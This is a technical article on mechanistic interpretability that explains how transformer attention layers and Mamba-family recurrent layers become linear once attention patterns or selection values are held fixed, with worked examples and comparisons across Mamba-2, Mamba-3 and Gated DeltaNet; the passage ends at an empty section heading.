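# Analysing Mamba with its selection values held fixed: linear path expansion of selective state-space models

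## Frozen attention patterns and selective state-space layers

Linear path expansion rewrites a language model's output on a given text as a sum of terms. Each term follows one route from an input token (a word or a piece of one) through some of the model's layers to the score of a possible next token. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which uses a neural network's weights and internal values to work out how the network produces its outputs. Researchers developed the method for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Mamba is instead a recurrent architecture, which processes text from left to right and carries a memory of fixed size. Neither a transformer's attention layers nor Mamba's layers are linear, so for both architectures the analyst must first record certain input-dependent quantities and hold them constant.

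Whether this step carries over to Mamba has some practical importance. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) lists Jamba, Falcon-Mamba, RecurrentGemma and Zamba among the state-space and hybrid models now released at scale, and observes that researchers are already applying transformer tools to them.

### Attention with the pattern saved

The transformer part of this analysis comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It starts with the residual stream, a vector the model keeps for each token, which begins as the token's embedding. Each layer reads this vector through a linear map, computes an output, and adds it back to the vector. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

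Elhage and colleagues worked with toy models of at most two layers. Their most drastic simplification was to leave out the MLP layers, which pass each token's vector separately through a nonlinear activation function. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they call their absence a major weakness. Ignoring layer normalization, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer, is a smaller simplification. Most of that operation is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which an analyst can fold into the neighbouring weights. The rest divides the vector by a number that varies from token to token, which scales every path through that point equally but makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different sets of layers.

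An attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information between tokens in three steps. It computes a value vector for every token, v_j = W_V x_j. For each token i it forms a weighted sum of the value vectors up to that point, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Then it multiplies by an output matrix and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream. The weights A_ij make up the attention pattern, a table with one row per token, in which each row sums to one. With x standing for all the token vectors at once, the three steps collapse into one line:

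h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The tensor product ⊗ means that the two factors act on different dimensions of the data. A mixes vectors across positions, and W_O W_V transforms each vector in the same way regardless of its position. The head is nonlinear only because of how A is computed from "query" and "key" vectors: A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x), with later tokens masked out. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total.

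A one-layer model is then a product of three maps: the embedding W_E, the attention layer (the identity plus the heads), and the unembedding. Path expansion consists of multiplying this product out. With t for the tokens, written as vectors with a single one in them,

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t

where h runs over the heads. The first term is the direct path, from a token's embedding straight to the output. Since it moves nothing between positions, it can express only which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term belongs to one head, and the terms add up exactly to the model's output.

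Each head's term contains two tables of vocabulary size by vocabulary size. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, gives the score with which one token attends to another. The OV circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives a token's effect on the logits when it receives attention. (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) leaves out the embeddings and uses the same two names for the products of the head's own weight matrices.) With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read through. Still, the factored form explains some odd errors. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because the QK table doesn't depend on the output token and the OV table doesn't depend on the attending token.

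Separating the QK and OV circuits can help explain why a model fails. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on sequences such as "John Mary John", where the correct continuation is the name that has occurred only once. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. Its OV circuit correctly made each name raise its own score, but its QK circuit made the final token attend to both names about equally, so both scores rose by about the same amount. A second head in the same layer brought accuracy to 100%.

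Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two circuits separately, even though the model always runs them together. They run the model once on a text and save every head's attention pattern, then run it again with the saved patterns inserted instead of computing new ones. Each A^h is now a matrix of constants, and every other factor in the expansion was already constant, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. On the original text, the second run reproduces the first exactly. The frozen and live models differ only when the input changes. Doubling an early token's embedding doubles its contribution to every later logit in the frozen model. In the live model, it also changes the scores that go into the softmax, which shifts attention between that token and the others.

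With more than one layer, a later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways, which Adhikari summarises. The output can enter the later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition lets it pass on information the earlier head has already moved. V-composition alone yields another term of the familiar form, (A^{h₂} A^{h₁}) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^{h₂} W_OV^{h₁} W_E), where W_OV is short for W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Freezing the attention patterns makes all these terms explicit, but it hides how Q- and K-composition shaped the patterns, because the patterns are now constants.

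Freezing the attention patterns hides how they were computed, and the best-known circuit in the paper, the induction head, shows why this is a real loss. An induction head continues repeated sequences. When a token occurs a second time, the head attends to the token that followed the first occurrence and copies it. It finds that token with the help of a head in the layer below, which marks each token with the identity of its predecessor. This mark reaches the induction head through its keys. With the patterns frozen, the copying is still visible, but the lower head's contribution is hidden in the fixed attention pattern. Virtual heads, which remain visible, mattered little in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, according to a test that reran the model on saved patterns with the longer paths removed. Adhikari's two-layer model likewise passed information between its layers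 mainly through queries and keys.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, nonetheless call freezing a standard approach, in which researchers first explain the model's behaviour given its attention patterns and then explain the patterns. They also froze the denominators of the normalization layers and replaced the MLP layers with more interpretable substitutes, so that their method could cover a production model. Researchers tend to postpone explaining the patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The frozen analysis correctly traced the model's answer, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but this explains very little without an account of why the model attended to that word. Kamath and colleagues concede that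 for many prompts this missing account is the most important part. Researchers can at least study it in transformers, because an attention score before the softmax is bilinear, meaning linear in each of the vectors at the query and key positions. Kamath and colleagues could therefore split the score into a sum of pairwise interactions.

### A recurrence that depends on its input

Attention is expensive because it compresses nothing. To produce the next token, a transformer consults stored keys and values for the entire preceding text. A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size instead, and everything depends on what goes into that state. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built their architecture around this problem. Its core is a state-space model, a recurrence borrowed from control theory, which runs separately in each channel, that is, in each coordinate of the layer's internal vector:

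h_t = Ā_t h_(t−1) + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the channel's input at token t, a single number, and y_t is its output. The state h_t is a short list of numbers, 16 of them in the models discussed below. Ā_t holds the decays, the factors by which the old state shrinks at each token; it is a diagonal matrix, so each entry of the state has its own decay and the entries do not mix. B̄_t determines where in the state the new input goes, and C_t determines what the layer reads out. (The letter A is an unlucky coincidence: in this literature it has nothing to do with attention patterns.)

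Earlier state-space models, the best known of which is S4, use the same Ā, B̄ and C at every token. The influence of one token on a later output therefore depends only on the distance between them. An input k steps back has weight C Ā^k B̄. The layer is a convolution with a fixed filter, which is fast to train and suits continuous signals such as audio. However, it cannot keep a name and skip the filler around it, because the filter's weights do not depend on what the tokens are. Gu and Dao showed this with a task called Selective Copying, in which a model must reproduce a few marked tokens scattered at random intervals among irrelevant ones. An S4 layer reached 18.3% accuracy, and the same layer with input-dependent parameters reached 97.0%.

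Mamba also has an output gate that multiplies the recurrence's output by values computed from the input, but in the same experiment this gate was not enough without selection. S4 inside the gated Mamba block scored 56.4%, against 99.8% for the selective recurrence in the same block. The gate acts on each token's output separately, so it cannot affect what the state retains from one token to the next.

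To make the recurrence selective, Gu and Dao compute three quantities afresh at every token. With x_t now standing for the whole vector of channels,

B_t = W_B x_t

C_t = W_C x_t

Δ_t = softplus(W_Δ x_t + b_Δ)

where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth function whose values are always positive. B_t is the write vector and C_t the read vector; all channels share them. Δ_t is the step size, with one value per channel. The quantities in the recurrence follow from these:

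Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A)

B̄_t = Δ_t B_t

The matrix A is learned and does not depend on the input. In their walkthrough of the Mamba code for interpretability researchers, Danielle and Paulo point out that the model stores it as A = −exp(A_log), which keeps A negative and so every decay between 0 and 1. They also note that the code computes B̄_t with the approximation above, which is accurate when Δ_t A is small, whereas the textbook rule for turning a continuous system into steps, given in Gu and Dao's paper, has a longer expression. The choice doesn't affect freezing, because either rule computes B̄_t before the recurrence uses it. The layer's selection values are its step sizes, decays, write vectors and read vectors.

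The step size does most of the steering. Take an entry of the state for which A = −1. A step size of 0.01 preserves 99% of the old content and writes the new input at a hundredth of its strength. A step size of 5 preserves less than 1% and in effect starts over. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with a state of one number, A = −1, B = 1 and the textbook rule, the recurrence becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t, with g_t = σ(z_t)

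where z_t is the linear function inside the softplus and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The derivation takes one line: exp(−softplus(z)) = 1/(1 + e^z) = 1 − σ(z), so the decay is 1 − g_t, and the write factor under that rule is one minus the decay. This is the gate of older recurrent networks, and it makes visible that forgetting and writing hang on the same number. Gu and Dao left A independent of the input for a related reason. It affects the recurrence only in the product Δ_t A, which varies with the input anyway.

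An attention weight depends on a comparison between two tokens, and the softmax normalises it across all earlier tokens. By contrast, *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) stresses that Mamba's selection values, which control how a token enters the state, how fast the state fades and how the layer reads it, come only from the current token's representation. The model therefore sets how strongly to write a token before it processes any later token for which it may be relevant.

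The recurrence is part of a larger block, and a Mamba model stacks these blocks without separate attention or MLP layers. In the 370-million-parameter model that Danielle and Paulo describe, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. The block normalizes the incoming vector, and two input projections each expand it to 2,048 channels, one copy for the recurrence and one for the output gate. On the first copy, a short convolution combines each channel's current value with its values at the three preceding tokens, and the block then applies the nonlinear function SiLU(z) = z σ(z). The result is the value stream, which the recurrence stores and carries, and the block also computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from it. The selection values at one layer therefore depend on a window of four tokens. After the recurrence, the block adds a learned multiple of the recurrence's current input, and the output gate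 multiplies each channel by the SiLU of the second copy. An output projection then brings the result back to 1,024 dimensions, and the block adds it to the residual stream.

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) describes normalization as the last operation, applied to the sum of the block's input and output, but the code applies it first, before the input projections. The code's order is more convenient for path expansion because it keeps the residual stream a plain sum of the embedding and block outputs, as in the transformer.

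Later versions of Mamba change the recurrence. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and the channels in each head share one step size. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* points out that this makes the head, rather than the channel, the natural unit of analysis. *Mamba-3* (2026) discretises the continuous system differently and allows complex-valued state transitions.

Linear path expansion treats Mamba's step sizes, write vectors, read vectors and decays the way transformer analysts treat attention patterns. The analyst runs the model once, records these values at every token and in every layer, and then holds them constant. Each recurrence is then linear in the value stream it carries. Ali and colleagues showed, by unrolling the recurrence, that it acts on that stream as a matrix much like an attention pattern.

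## Unrolling one layer with its selection values held fixed

Ali and colleagues, who first released their paper in 2024 and published it with the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025, needed only a few lines of algebra for the unrolling. Take one channel of a Mamba-1 layer, run the model on some text, and record the decays Ā_t, the write factors B̄_t = Δ_t B_t and the read vectors C_t at every token. If the state starts empty, its first three values are

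h_1 = B̄_1 x_1

h_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + B̄_2 x_2

h_3 = Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + B̄_3 x_3

Each new token multiplies everything already in the state by its own decay and then adds a term of its own. Multiplying by C_i turns the state into the output, which is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

y_i = Σ_(j≤i) α_ij x_j, with α_ij = C_i (Ā_i Ā_(i−1) ⋯ Ā_(j+1)) B̄_j

The weights α_ij form a lower-triangular matrix with one row and one column per token. This is the channel's hidden attention matrix, and it reduces the recurrence to y = αx. Each weight has three factors. B̄_j is the strength and direction with which token j enters the state, the middle factor is the product of the decays at tokens j+1 through i and determines how much of that contribution remains, and C_i determines what the layer reads out at token i. The product excludes token j's own decay because that acts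 only on what the state held before j arrived. When i = j, the product is empty and the weight is C_i B̄_i.

Two details of real models leave the form unchanged. If the state starts with a nonzero h_0 from earlier text, the sum gains the term C_i Ā_i ⋯ Ā_1 h_0. A Mamba block also adds a learned multiple of the current input after the recurrence, which only adds a constant to the diagonal of α.

Ali and colleagues call the result a data-controlled linear operator, where "data-controlled" means that the matrix depends on the input. An S4 layer's matrix is the same for every text, so an analyst has nothing to freeze. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, call a layer attention only if its mixing weights are a function of the input. Mamba meets this condition, so its matrix holds only for the text on which the analyst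 recorded it.

The unrolling works because h_t depends linearly on h_(t−1) and the selection values come from the layer's input, never from its state. Older recurrent networks lack this property. In an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers, both the gates and the new content are nonlinear functions of the network's previous output, so holding the gates fixed would still leave a nonlinearity in the recurrence. The blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* notes that general nonlinear recurrences such as the LSTM cannot be written as one matrix multiplication. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, point out that designers of modern recurrent layers removed the gates' dependence on the previous state so that the layers could process all tokens of a training text in parallel. A side effect of that change is that interpretability researchers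 can analyse these layers with the gates held fixed.

### How many matrices, and of what kind

Each Mamba-1 channel has its own step sizes and its own A, so each has its own α. The matrix of a single channel is itself a sum. Since the N entries of the state never mix, the formula splits into one term per entry:

α_ij = Σ_m C_i[m] (Ā_i[m] ⋯ Ā_(j+1)[m]) B̄_j[m], for m = 1 to N

In the 370-million-parameter model, each block has 2,048 channels with 16 state entries per channel, so it has 2,048 hidden attention matrices built from 32,768 smaller ones. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels to a small vision transformer with 3 heads per layer, and estimate that the Mamba has roughly 100N times as many attention matrices, where N is the number of state entries per channel. The main figure they report is three orders of magnitude more attention matrices than in a transformer.

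The matrices follow a common pattern and vary less than that count suggests, because all channels in a block share B_t and C_t and differ only in A and Δ_t.

The size of the state also limits what any one of them can look like. Pick a token s somewhere in the text and consider only the weights that link tokens up to s with tokens after s. Each of these weights factors at s:

α_ij = (C_i Ā_i ⋯ Ā_(s+1)) (Ā_s ⋯ Ā_(j+1) B̄_j)

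The left bracket is a row of N numbers that depends only on i, and the right bracket is a column of N numbers that depends only on j. This block of the matrix therefore has rank at most N, so no more than N of its rows are linearly independent, however long the text. This limit reflects the layer's fixed memory, since any information carried from before s to after s has to pass through N numbers. Mathematicians call such matrices semiseparable. Softmax attention has no such limit, and *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* treats it as the case where N is infinite.

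An analyst rarely has to write out the matrices. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the 2,048 matrices of one block would hold about a billion nonzero entries. The analyst can instead rerun the recurrence, using the saved selection values rather than computing new ones. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) describe the recurrence as an efficient algorithm for multiplying by the matrix, requiring an amount of computation that grows linearly with the length of the text.

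### Three tokens by hand

A very small case shows what freezing preserves and what it loses. Let the layer have one channel and a state of one number, with A = −1. To keep the arithmetic clean, replace the softplus by a straight line, Δ_t = x_t ln 2. The recorded input is x = (1, 1, 1), so every step size is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and every decay is exp(−ln 2) = 1/2. The write vectors are B = (1, 2, 1), and the read vector at the third token is C_3 = 2. The third row of the hidden attention matrix is then

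α_31 = 2 · 1/4 · ln 2 = 0.5 ln 2

α_32 = 2 · 1/2 · 2 ln 2 = 2 ln 2

α_33 = 2 · 1 · ln 2 = 2 ln 2

and the output is y_3 = 4.5 ln 2 = 3.119. The recurrence itself arrives at the same number: the state goes from ln 2 to 2.5 ln 2 to 2.25 ln 2, and the read vector doubles the last value. The second and third tokens contribute equally. The layer wrote the second token twice as strongly, but the third token's decay then halved it.

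Now double the second input, so that x = (1, 2, 1). In the frozen layer the weights stay as they are, and only the second term changes:

y_3 = (0.5 · 1 + 2 · 2 + 2 · 1) ln 2 = 6.5 ln 2 = 4.505

The live layer computes a new step size for the second token, 2 ln 2. Its decay falls to 1/4 and its write factor rises to 4 ln 2, which changes the row of weights to 0.25, 4 and 2 times ln 2:

y_3 = (0.25 · 1 + 4 · 2 + 2 · 1) ln 2 = 10.25 ln 2 = 7.105

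The live output rises by 5.75 ln 2, but the frozen layer's output rises by only 2 ln 2, about a third as much. The frozen layer also does not capture an interaction in the live layer, where the first token's contribution halves even though that token did not change.

If anything, the example understates the error from freezing, because it keeps B_2 at 2, whereas a real layer also computes the write vector from the input. If B_2 doubled along with x_2, the live output would be 18.25 ln 2, or 12.650.

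### Replay and prediction

Calling a frozen Mamba layer "exact" can mean two things. The first is that it reproduces the original output on the recorded input, as a transformer with saved attention patterns does. This is true for every Mamba-1 layer, up to rounding error, because the derivation used no approximation. The second is that it gives the output the model would produce for a different input, which is false by a wide margin in the example.

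Exact replay alone is a weak property. A row of three equal weights, 1.5 ln 2 each, would also turn the input (1, 1, 1) into 4.5 ln 2, as would any other row with the same sum. The matrix α is preferable because, with the selection values saved, y = αx holds for every value stream, while the equal weights fail as soon as one of the inputs changes. The matrix therefore supports a counterfactual about an edited network, in which changes to the value stream no longer affect the step sizes or the write and read vectors. This edit is rather artificial in Mamba-1, where the block computes those quantities from the value stream itself. In Mamba-2, Dao and Gu moved the corresponding projections to the beginning of the block, where they run in parallel with the projection that produces the values.

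One might hope that the frozen layer is at least right about small changes, the way a tangent is right about a curve near the point where it touches. It isn't. With x_2 free and everything else as before, the live output in the example is

y_3 = (2^(−x_2) + 2 x_2² + 2) ln 2

Raising x_2 from 1 to 1.01 adds about 0.037 ln 2 to the original layer's output but 0.02 ln 2 to the frozen layer's. The ratio between the two gets hardly any closer to 1 as the change shrinks, because freezing drops every route by which x_2 affects the output through the step size, and those routes have nonzero slopes at the recorded input.

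In this layer, the frozen matrix understates the effect of doubling the second token but overstates the effect of deleting it. Setting x_2 to zero lowers the frozen output by 2 ln 2 but the live output by only 1.5 ln 2, because a step size of zero also means no decay, so more of the first token's contribution remains.

The size of the gap depends on details such as the rule for computing the write factor, even though the layer replays its own recorded input exactly under either rule. Under the textbook rule, the example's write factor would be (1 − Ā_t) B_t, which never exceeds B_t, however large the step size. The same layer would then give 2.25 on the recorded input. After the doubling, it would give 3.25 frozen and 4.125 live, a much smaller gap.

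Real tangents can also be inaccurate for large changes. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, measure how much a model's score for a fixed response changes when they mask part of the prompt, and divide this change among the masked tokens. They argue that derivatives taken on the original run generally cannot reconstruct such a change, because the values, keys, queries and gates in a recurrent layer all change together. They instead record one run with the original prompt and one with the masked prompt, and build every local slope from both. The resulting token scores add up to the measured change, which values recorded on a single run cannot guarantee.

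### What there is to freeze in later designs

Other recurrent layers now need explaining more than Mamba-1 does. According to the overview page *hybrid attention*, the Nemotron 3 models contain Mamba-2 layers, and Qwen3.5 combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer from a related line of research. The *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a November 2026 fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B in which 48 of the 64 layers are DeltaNet-type layers. All these recurrences become linear in their values once an analyst fixes certain quantities, which differ between layer types.

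| Layer | What a new token does to the stored state | What it adds | What the analyst records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | Shrinks each entry by its own decay | Its own input | Step sizes per channel, B, C |
| Mamba-2 | Shrinks the whole state by one decay per head | Its own input | Step sizes per head, B, C |
| Mamba-3 | Shrinks the state by one decay and rotates pairs of entries | A mixture of its own input and the previous token's | Step sizes, decays, mixing weights, rotation angles, B, C |
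| Gated DeltaNet | Shrinks the state by one decay and erases along the current key | Its own value, scaled by a write strength | Decays, write strengths, keys, queries |

**Mamba-2.** Dao and Gu replaced the diagonal matrix Ā_t by a single number a_t, which multiplies every entry of the state alike. They also let many channels share it: a head is typically 64 or 128 channels wide, where Mamba-1 in effect has heads of width one. In the formula for α_ij the decays are now plain numbers, and they move out of the matrix product:

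α_ij = (a_i a_(i−1) ⋯ a_(j+1)) · C_iᵀ B_j

Here B_j already includes the step size, as in Dao and Gu's notation. *Mamba-3* writes the step size separately and puts it into the mask, so the formulas are easy to confuse. For the whole text, M = L ∘ (C Bᵀ), where ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. L is a decay mask, with ones on the diagonal and numbers that shrink towards the lower left. C Bᵀ contains the product of a read vector and a write vector for each pair of tokens, where attention would have its query–key scores.

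This separation is generally impossible in Mamba-1 because the entries of the state decay at different rates. The matrix of one Mamba-1 channel is instead a sum of N such products, each with its own mask. The two designs coincide in the three-token example because its state has only one entry. There, the products of C_3 with the write vectors are 2, 4 and 2, and the mask values are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Multiplying each product by its mask value and by ln 2 gives the same weights as before.

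Since all channels in a head share one matrix, a block with 2,048 channels and a head width of 64 would have 32 matrices instead of 2,048. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) repeats the unrolling for Mamba-2 layers in models that process video and text, which extends the result beyond language models. Dao and Gu concede that the simpler decay makes the layer slightly less expressive, but it also lets the layer run two to eight times as fast as with Mamba's original algorithm.

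**Mamba-3.** *Mamba-3* changes three things that affect the frozen form. The first is the write. When a token arrives, the layer adds not only that token's input but also a share of the previous one:

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + (1 − λ_t) Δ_t a_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + λ_t Δ_t B_t x_t

The mixing weight λ_t lies between 0 and 1, and the layer computes it from the input, so it joins the list of selection values. Setting it to 1 recovers Mamba-2. The name of the scheme, exponential-trapezoidal, comes from the trapezoidal rule for approximating an integral from both ends of an interval. The update remains linear in the inputs, and unrolling it gives, for j < i,

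α_ij = (a_i ⋯ a_(j+1)) · (λ_j Δ_j + (1 − λ_(j+1)) Δ_(j+1)) · C_iᵀ B_j

whereas the diagonal weights are λ_i Δ_i C_iᵀ B_i. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, the developers' own walk-through, writes out the first few steps and arrives at the same structure as a product of two matrices, the decay mask of Mamba-2 and a matrix with only two nonzero bands. The middle factor has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Unlike in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, how strongly the layer writes a token also depends on the following token, through that token's step size and mixing weight. If every λ in the three-token example were 1/2, the weights would be 0.5, 2 and 1 times ln 2. The two earlier tokens would count as much as before, and the current token would have only half its weight until the next one came.

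The second change is a complex-valued decay. In real numbers, the layer shrinks pairs of state entries at each token and also rotates them by an input-dependent angle Δ_t θ_t. The product of read and write vectors becomes C_iᵀ R_i ⋯ R_(j+1) B_j, where each R is a rotation. Rotations in the same plane commute, so only the total angle between token j and token i matters. The implementation therefore applies the accumulated rotations to B and C first, then runs an ordinary recurrence. The analysis records the angles as additional constants.

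The problem that motivated these constants shows how much they can hide. To decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones, a layer can hold one arrow in its state and turn it by half a circle at every 1. *Mamba-3* gives this update, h_t = R(π x_t) h_(t−1), as its example of what real decays cannot do. After the string 1, 0, 1 the arrow points the way it started. If the middle digit is changed to 1, the live layer ends with the arrow reversed, but the frozen layer keeps the recorded angles and ends where it did before. The frozen layer replays the original string perfectly, but because the digits act on the state only through the rotation, it contains the answer and nothing of how the digits determined it. This solution is idealised, and a trained network may do something messier. Still, the rotations clearly matter for the task, since Mamba-3 reached a scaled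 accuracy of 100% on it, compared with 2.3% without rotations and 0.9% for Mamba-2.

The third change is that the layer normalizes B and C and then adds a learned bias to each. The recurrence receives them only after these steps, so the analyst records the finished vectors and the frozen form stays the same. The weights do change, because expanding (c_i + bias_C)ᵀ(b_j + bias_B) gives a term, bias_Cᵀbias_B, that is the same for every pair of tokens. Apart from the rotations, this term lets an earlier token influence a later one with a strength that depends on step sizes, mixing weights and decays, but not on how well the two tokens match. *Mamba-3* suggests that the biases make the layer behave more like a convolution, and its ablation is consistent with this. In a 440-million-parameter model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 16.68 without the biases and the trapezoidal update,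 16.49 with the update alone, and 15.72 with both. Restoring the short convolution made it slightly worse, at 15.85, so Mamba-3 omits it.

In a multi-input, multi-output variant, each head handles R scaled copies of its input and produces R outputs. The head splits into R² ordinary recurrences with the same decays, one for each pairing of an input copy with an output. When the head is frozen, each recurrence has its own hidden attention matrix. The paper's experiments use R = 4, which gives 16 matrices per head.

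**Gated DeltaNet.** Yang and colleagues started from a complaint about Mamba-2. A single decay makes the layer forget everything at the same rate, so it cannot drop one outdated item without weakening the rest. Their layer stores values under keys. Its state is a matrix S, and storing the value vector v under the key k means adding v kᵀ. Reading with a query q then returns v multiplied by the overlap kᵀq. At each token the layer shrinks the state by a_t, looks up what it currently holds under the new key, and replaces a fraction β_t of that with the new value:

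S_t = S_(t−1) T_t + β_t v_t k_tᵀ, with T_t = a_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

Because the keys have length one, setting β_t = 1 would erase everything the layer's state held along k_t. Setting β_t = 0 would only let the state decay.

At first sight this ought to defeat the unrolling, because what the layer writes now depends on what it has already stored. But the lookup is linear in the state, and the state is linear in the earlier values. With the keys, queries, decays and write strengths fixed, the output is still a weighted sum of values, o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j, with

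α_ij = β_j k_jᵀ T_(j+1) T_(j+2) ⋯ T_i q_i

The weight is again a single number for each pair of tokens, so all value channels in a head share one hidden attention matrix. Without the erasing term, each T_t would be the number a_t, and the formula would reduce to Mamba-2's.

The factors in this layer's product can no longer be rearranged freely. Decays are numbers, so they commute, as do rotations in a plane, but two erasures along different keys generally do not. Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0), and two later tokens erase completely, one along (1, 1)/√2 and the other along (0, 1), with no decay. If the diagonal erasure comes first, the first token's key becomes (0.5, −0.5) and then (0.5, 0), and a query (0, 1) returns none of that token's value. In the opposite order, the key ends up as (0.5, −0.5), and the same query returns −0.5 times the first token's value, although the original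 key had no overlap with that query. The tokens in between can therefore create a link or reverse its sign as well as weaken it, and an analyst cannot separate a decay mask from the matching of keys and queries.

The targeted erasure improved retrieval in tests by Yang and colleagues, who hid a passkey in repetitive filler text and asked models with 1.3 billion parameters to find it. At a length of 8,000 tokens, Mamba-2 succeeded in 30.4% of cases and Gated DeltaNet in 91.8%. The older DeltaNet, which erases but has no decay, reached 98.8%, which fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that decay harms long retention. When the models had to find a number hidden in essays of the same length instead of filler, Gated DeltaNet succeeded in only 29.6% of cases and Mamba-2 in 17.0%.

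Newer layers in this family have more gates but take the same form when those gates are held fixed. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates the direction along which the layer erases from the gate that controls what it writes, and gives each key coordinate its own decay rate. *ReWY* (2026) covers four such layers with one recurrence, in which the decay, erase gate and write gate may each be a vector instead of a number. Each of these gates multiplies either the state or the incoming value, so fixing them leaves the layer linear in its values. However, if the write gate has a separate entry for each value channel, the channels no longer share exactly the same matrix within a head, because the gate multiplies column j by a different factor in each channel.

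## How C, B, step sizes and decays decide where information goes

The hidden attention matrix of a frozen layer gives the weight of every earlier token. It doesn't explain why one token received more weight than another. In a transformer head, the QK circuit answers that question with a single matrix, and part of a Mamba weight has the same form. Let x_i be the value stream at token i, across all channels of a Mamba-1 layer. The read vector is C_i = W_C x_i and the write vector is B_j = W_B x_j, so

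C_i · B_j = x_iᵀ (W_Cᵀ W_B) x_j

This expression is linear in each of the two tokens' vectors, like an attention score before the softmax. W_C corresponds to the query matrix and W_B to the key matrix. Their product, W_Cᵀ W_B (S_Cᵀ S_B in Ali and colleagues' notation), has 2,048 rows and columns in the 370-million-parameter model, but its rank is at most 16 because the vectors C and B have only 16 entries each.

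In Mamba-2, the full weight is this score times a step size and a product of decays. In a Mamba-1 channel, whose state entries decay at different rates, the score becomes x_iᵀ (W_Cᵀ D_ij W_B) x_j, where D_ij is a diagonal matrix holding the 16 accumulated decays between the two tokens. The score therefore weights the state entries differently at different distances. Gu and Dao initialise the 16 values of A at −1, −2, …, −16. If the step sizes between two tokens add up to 1, the first state entry keeps 37% of the earlier token's contribution, the second 14%, and the last about a ten-millionth. Training can change these rates, but in a fresh model the score between distant tokens depends almost entirely on the first few entries.

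### Query, history and key

Ali and colleagues substitute the definitions of the selection values into the formula for α_ij and group the result into three factors:

α_ij = (W_C x_i)ᵀ · exp(A Σ_k Δ_k) · (Δ_j W_B x_j), for k = j+1 to i

They call the first factor the query and the last one the key. The middle factor, which has no counterpart in attention, carries the history between the two tokens. Up to this point the formula is exact. They then simplify it by replacing the softplus in each step size with ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With z_k for the linear function inside the softplus, this gives

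Query: W_C x_i

History: exp(A Σ z_k), summed only over tokens between j and i with z_k > 0

Key: ReLU(z_j) W_B x_j

The paper's first line correctly puts A inside the exponential, but its later lines print it outside. The simplified version is easy to interpret because a token with negative z_k neither writes nor erases anything.

Replacing softplus with ReLU is also a rough approximation. Gu and Dao initialise the step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. Softplus produces these values when z_k is between about −6.9 and −2.3, where ReLU gives zero. After a hundred tokens with a step size of 0.01, a state entry with A = −1 keeps 37% of its old content, whereas in the ReLU version it keeps all of it. An analyst who has saved the step sizes can use the exact formula instead.

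Researchers also disagree on which factor the step size belongs to. Ali and colleagues and *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* include it in the key. Ren, Li and Liu (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning*, include it in the value and treat C_i · B_j alone as the attention score. Both conventions give the same weight, but they change how many keys Mamba-1 appears to have. Each channel has its own step size, so the first convention gives every channel its own keys, while the second gives the layer one set.

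The second convention shows more clearly how little the channels differ. Each transformer head has its own QK matrix, while all 2,048 channels of a Mamba-1 layer share one W_Cᵀ W_B. A channel can write more strongly than its neighbour or retain information for longer, but it can select different content only indirectly, by letting some state entries fade faster than others. Mamba-2's heads share B and C too. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this sharing affects recall in a simplified layer that retrieves facts from its context. In that layer, heads with shared read and write vectors recall no better than a single head of the same overall size. Giving each head its own vectors enlarges the effective state and improves recall, but adds parameters.

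### Weights without a softmax

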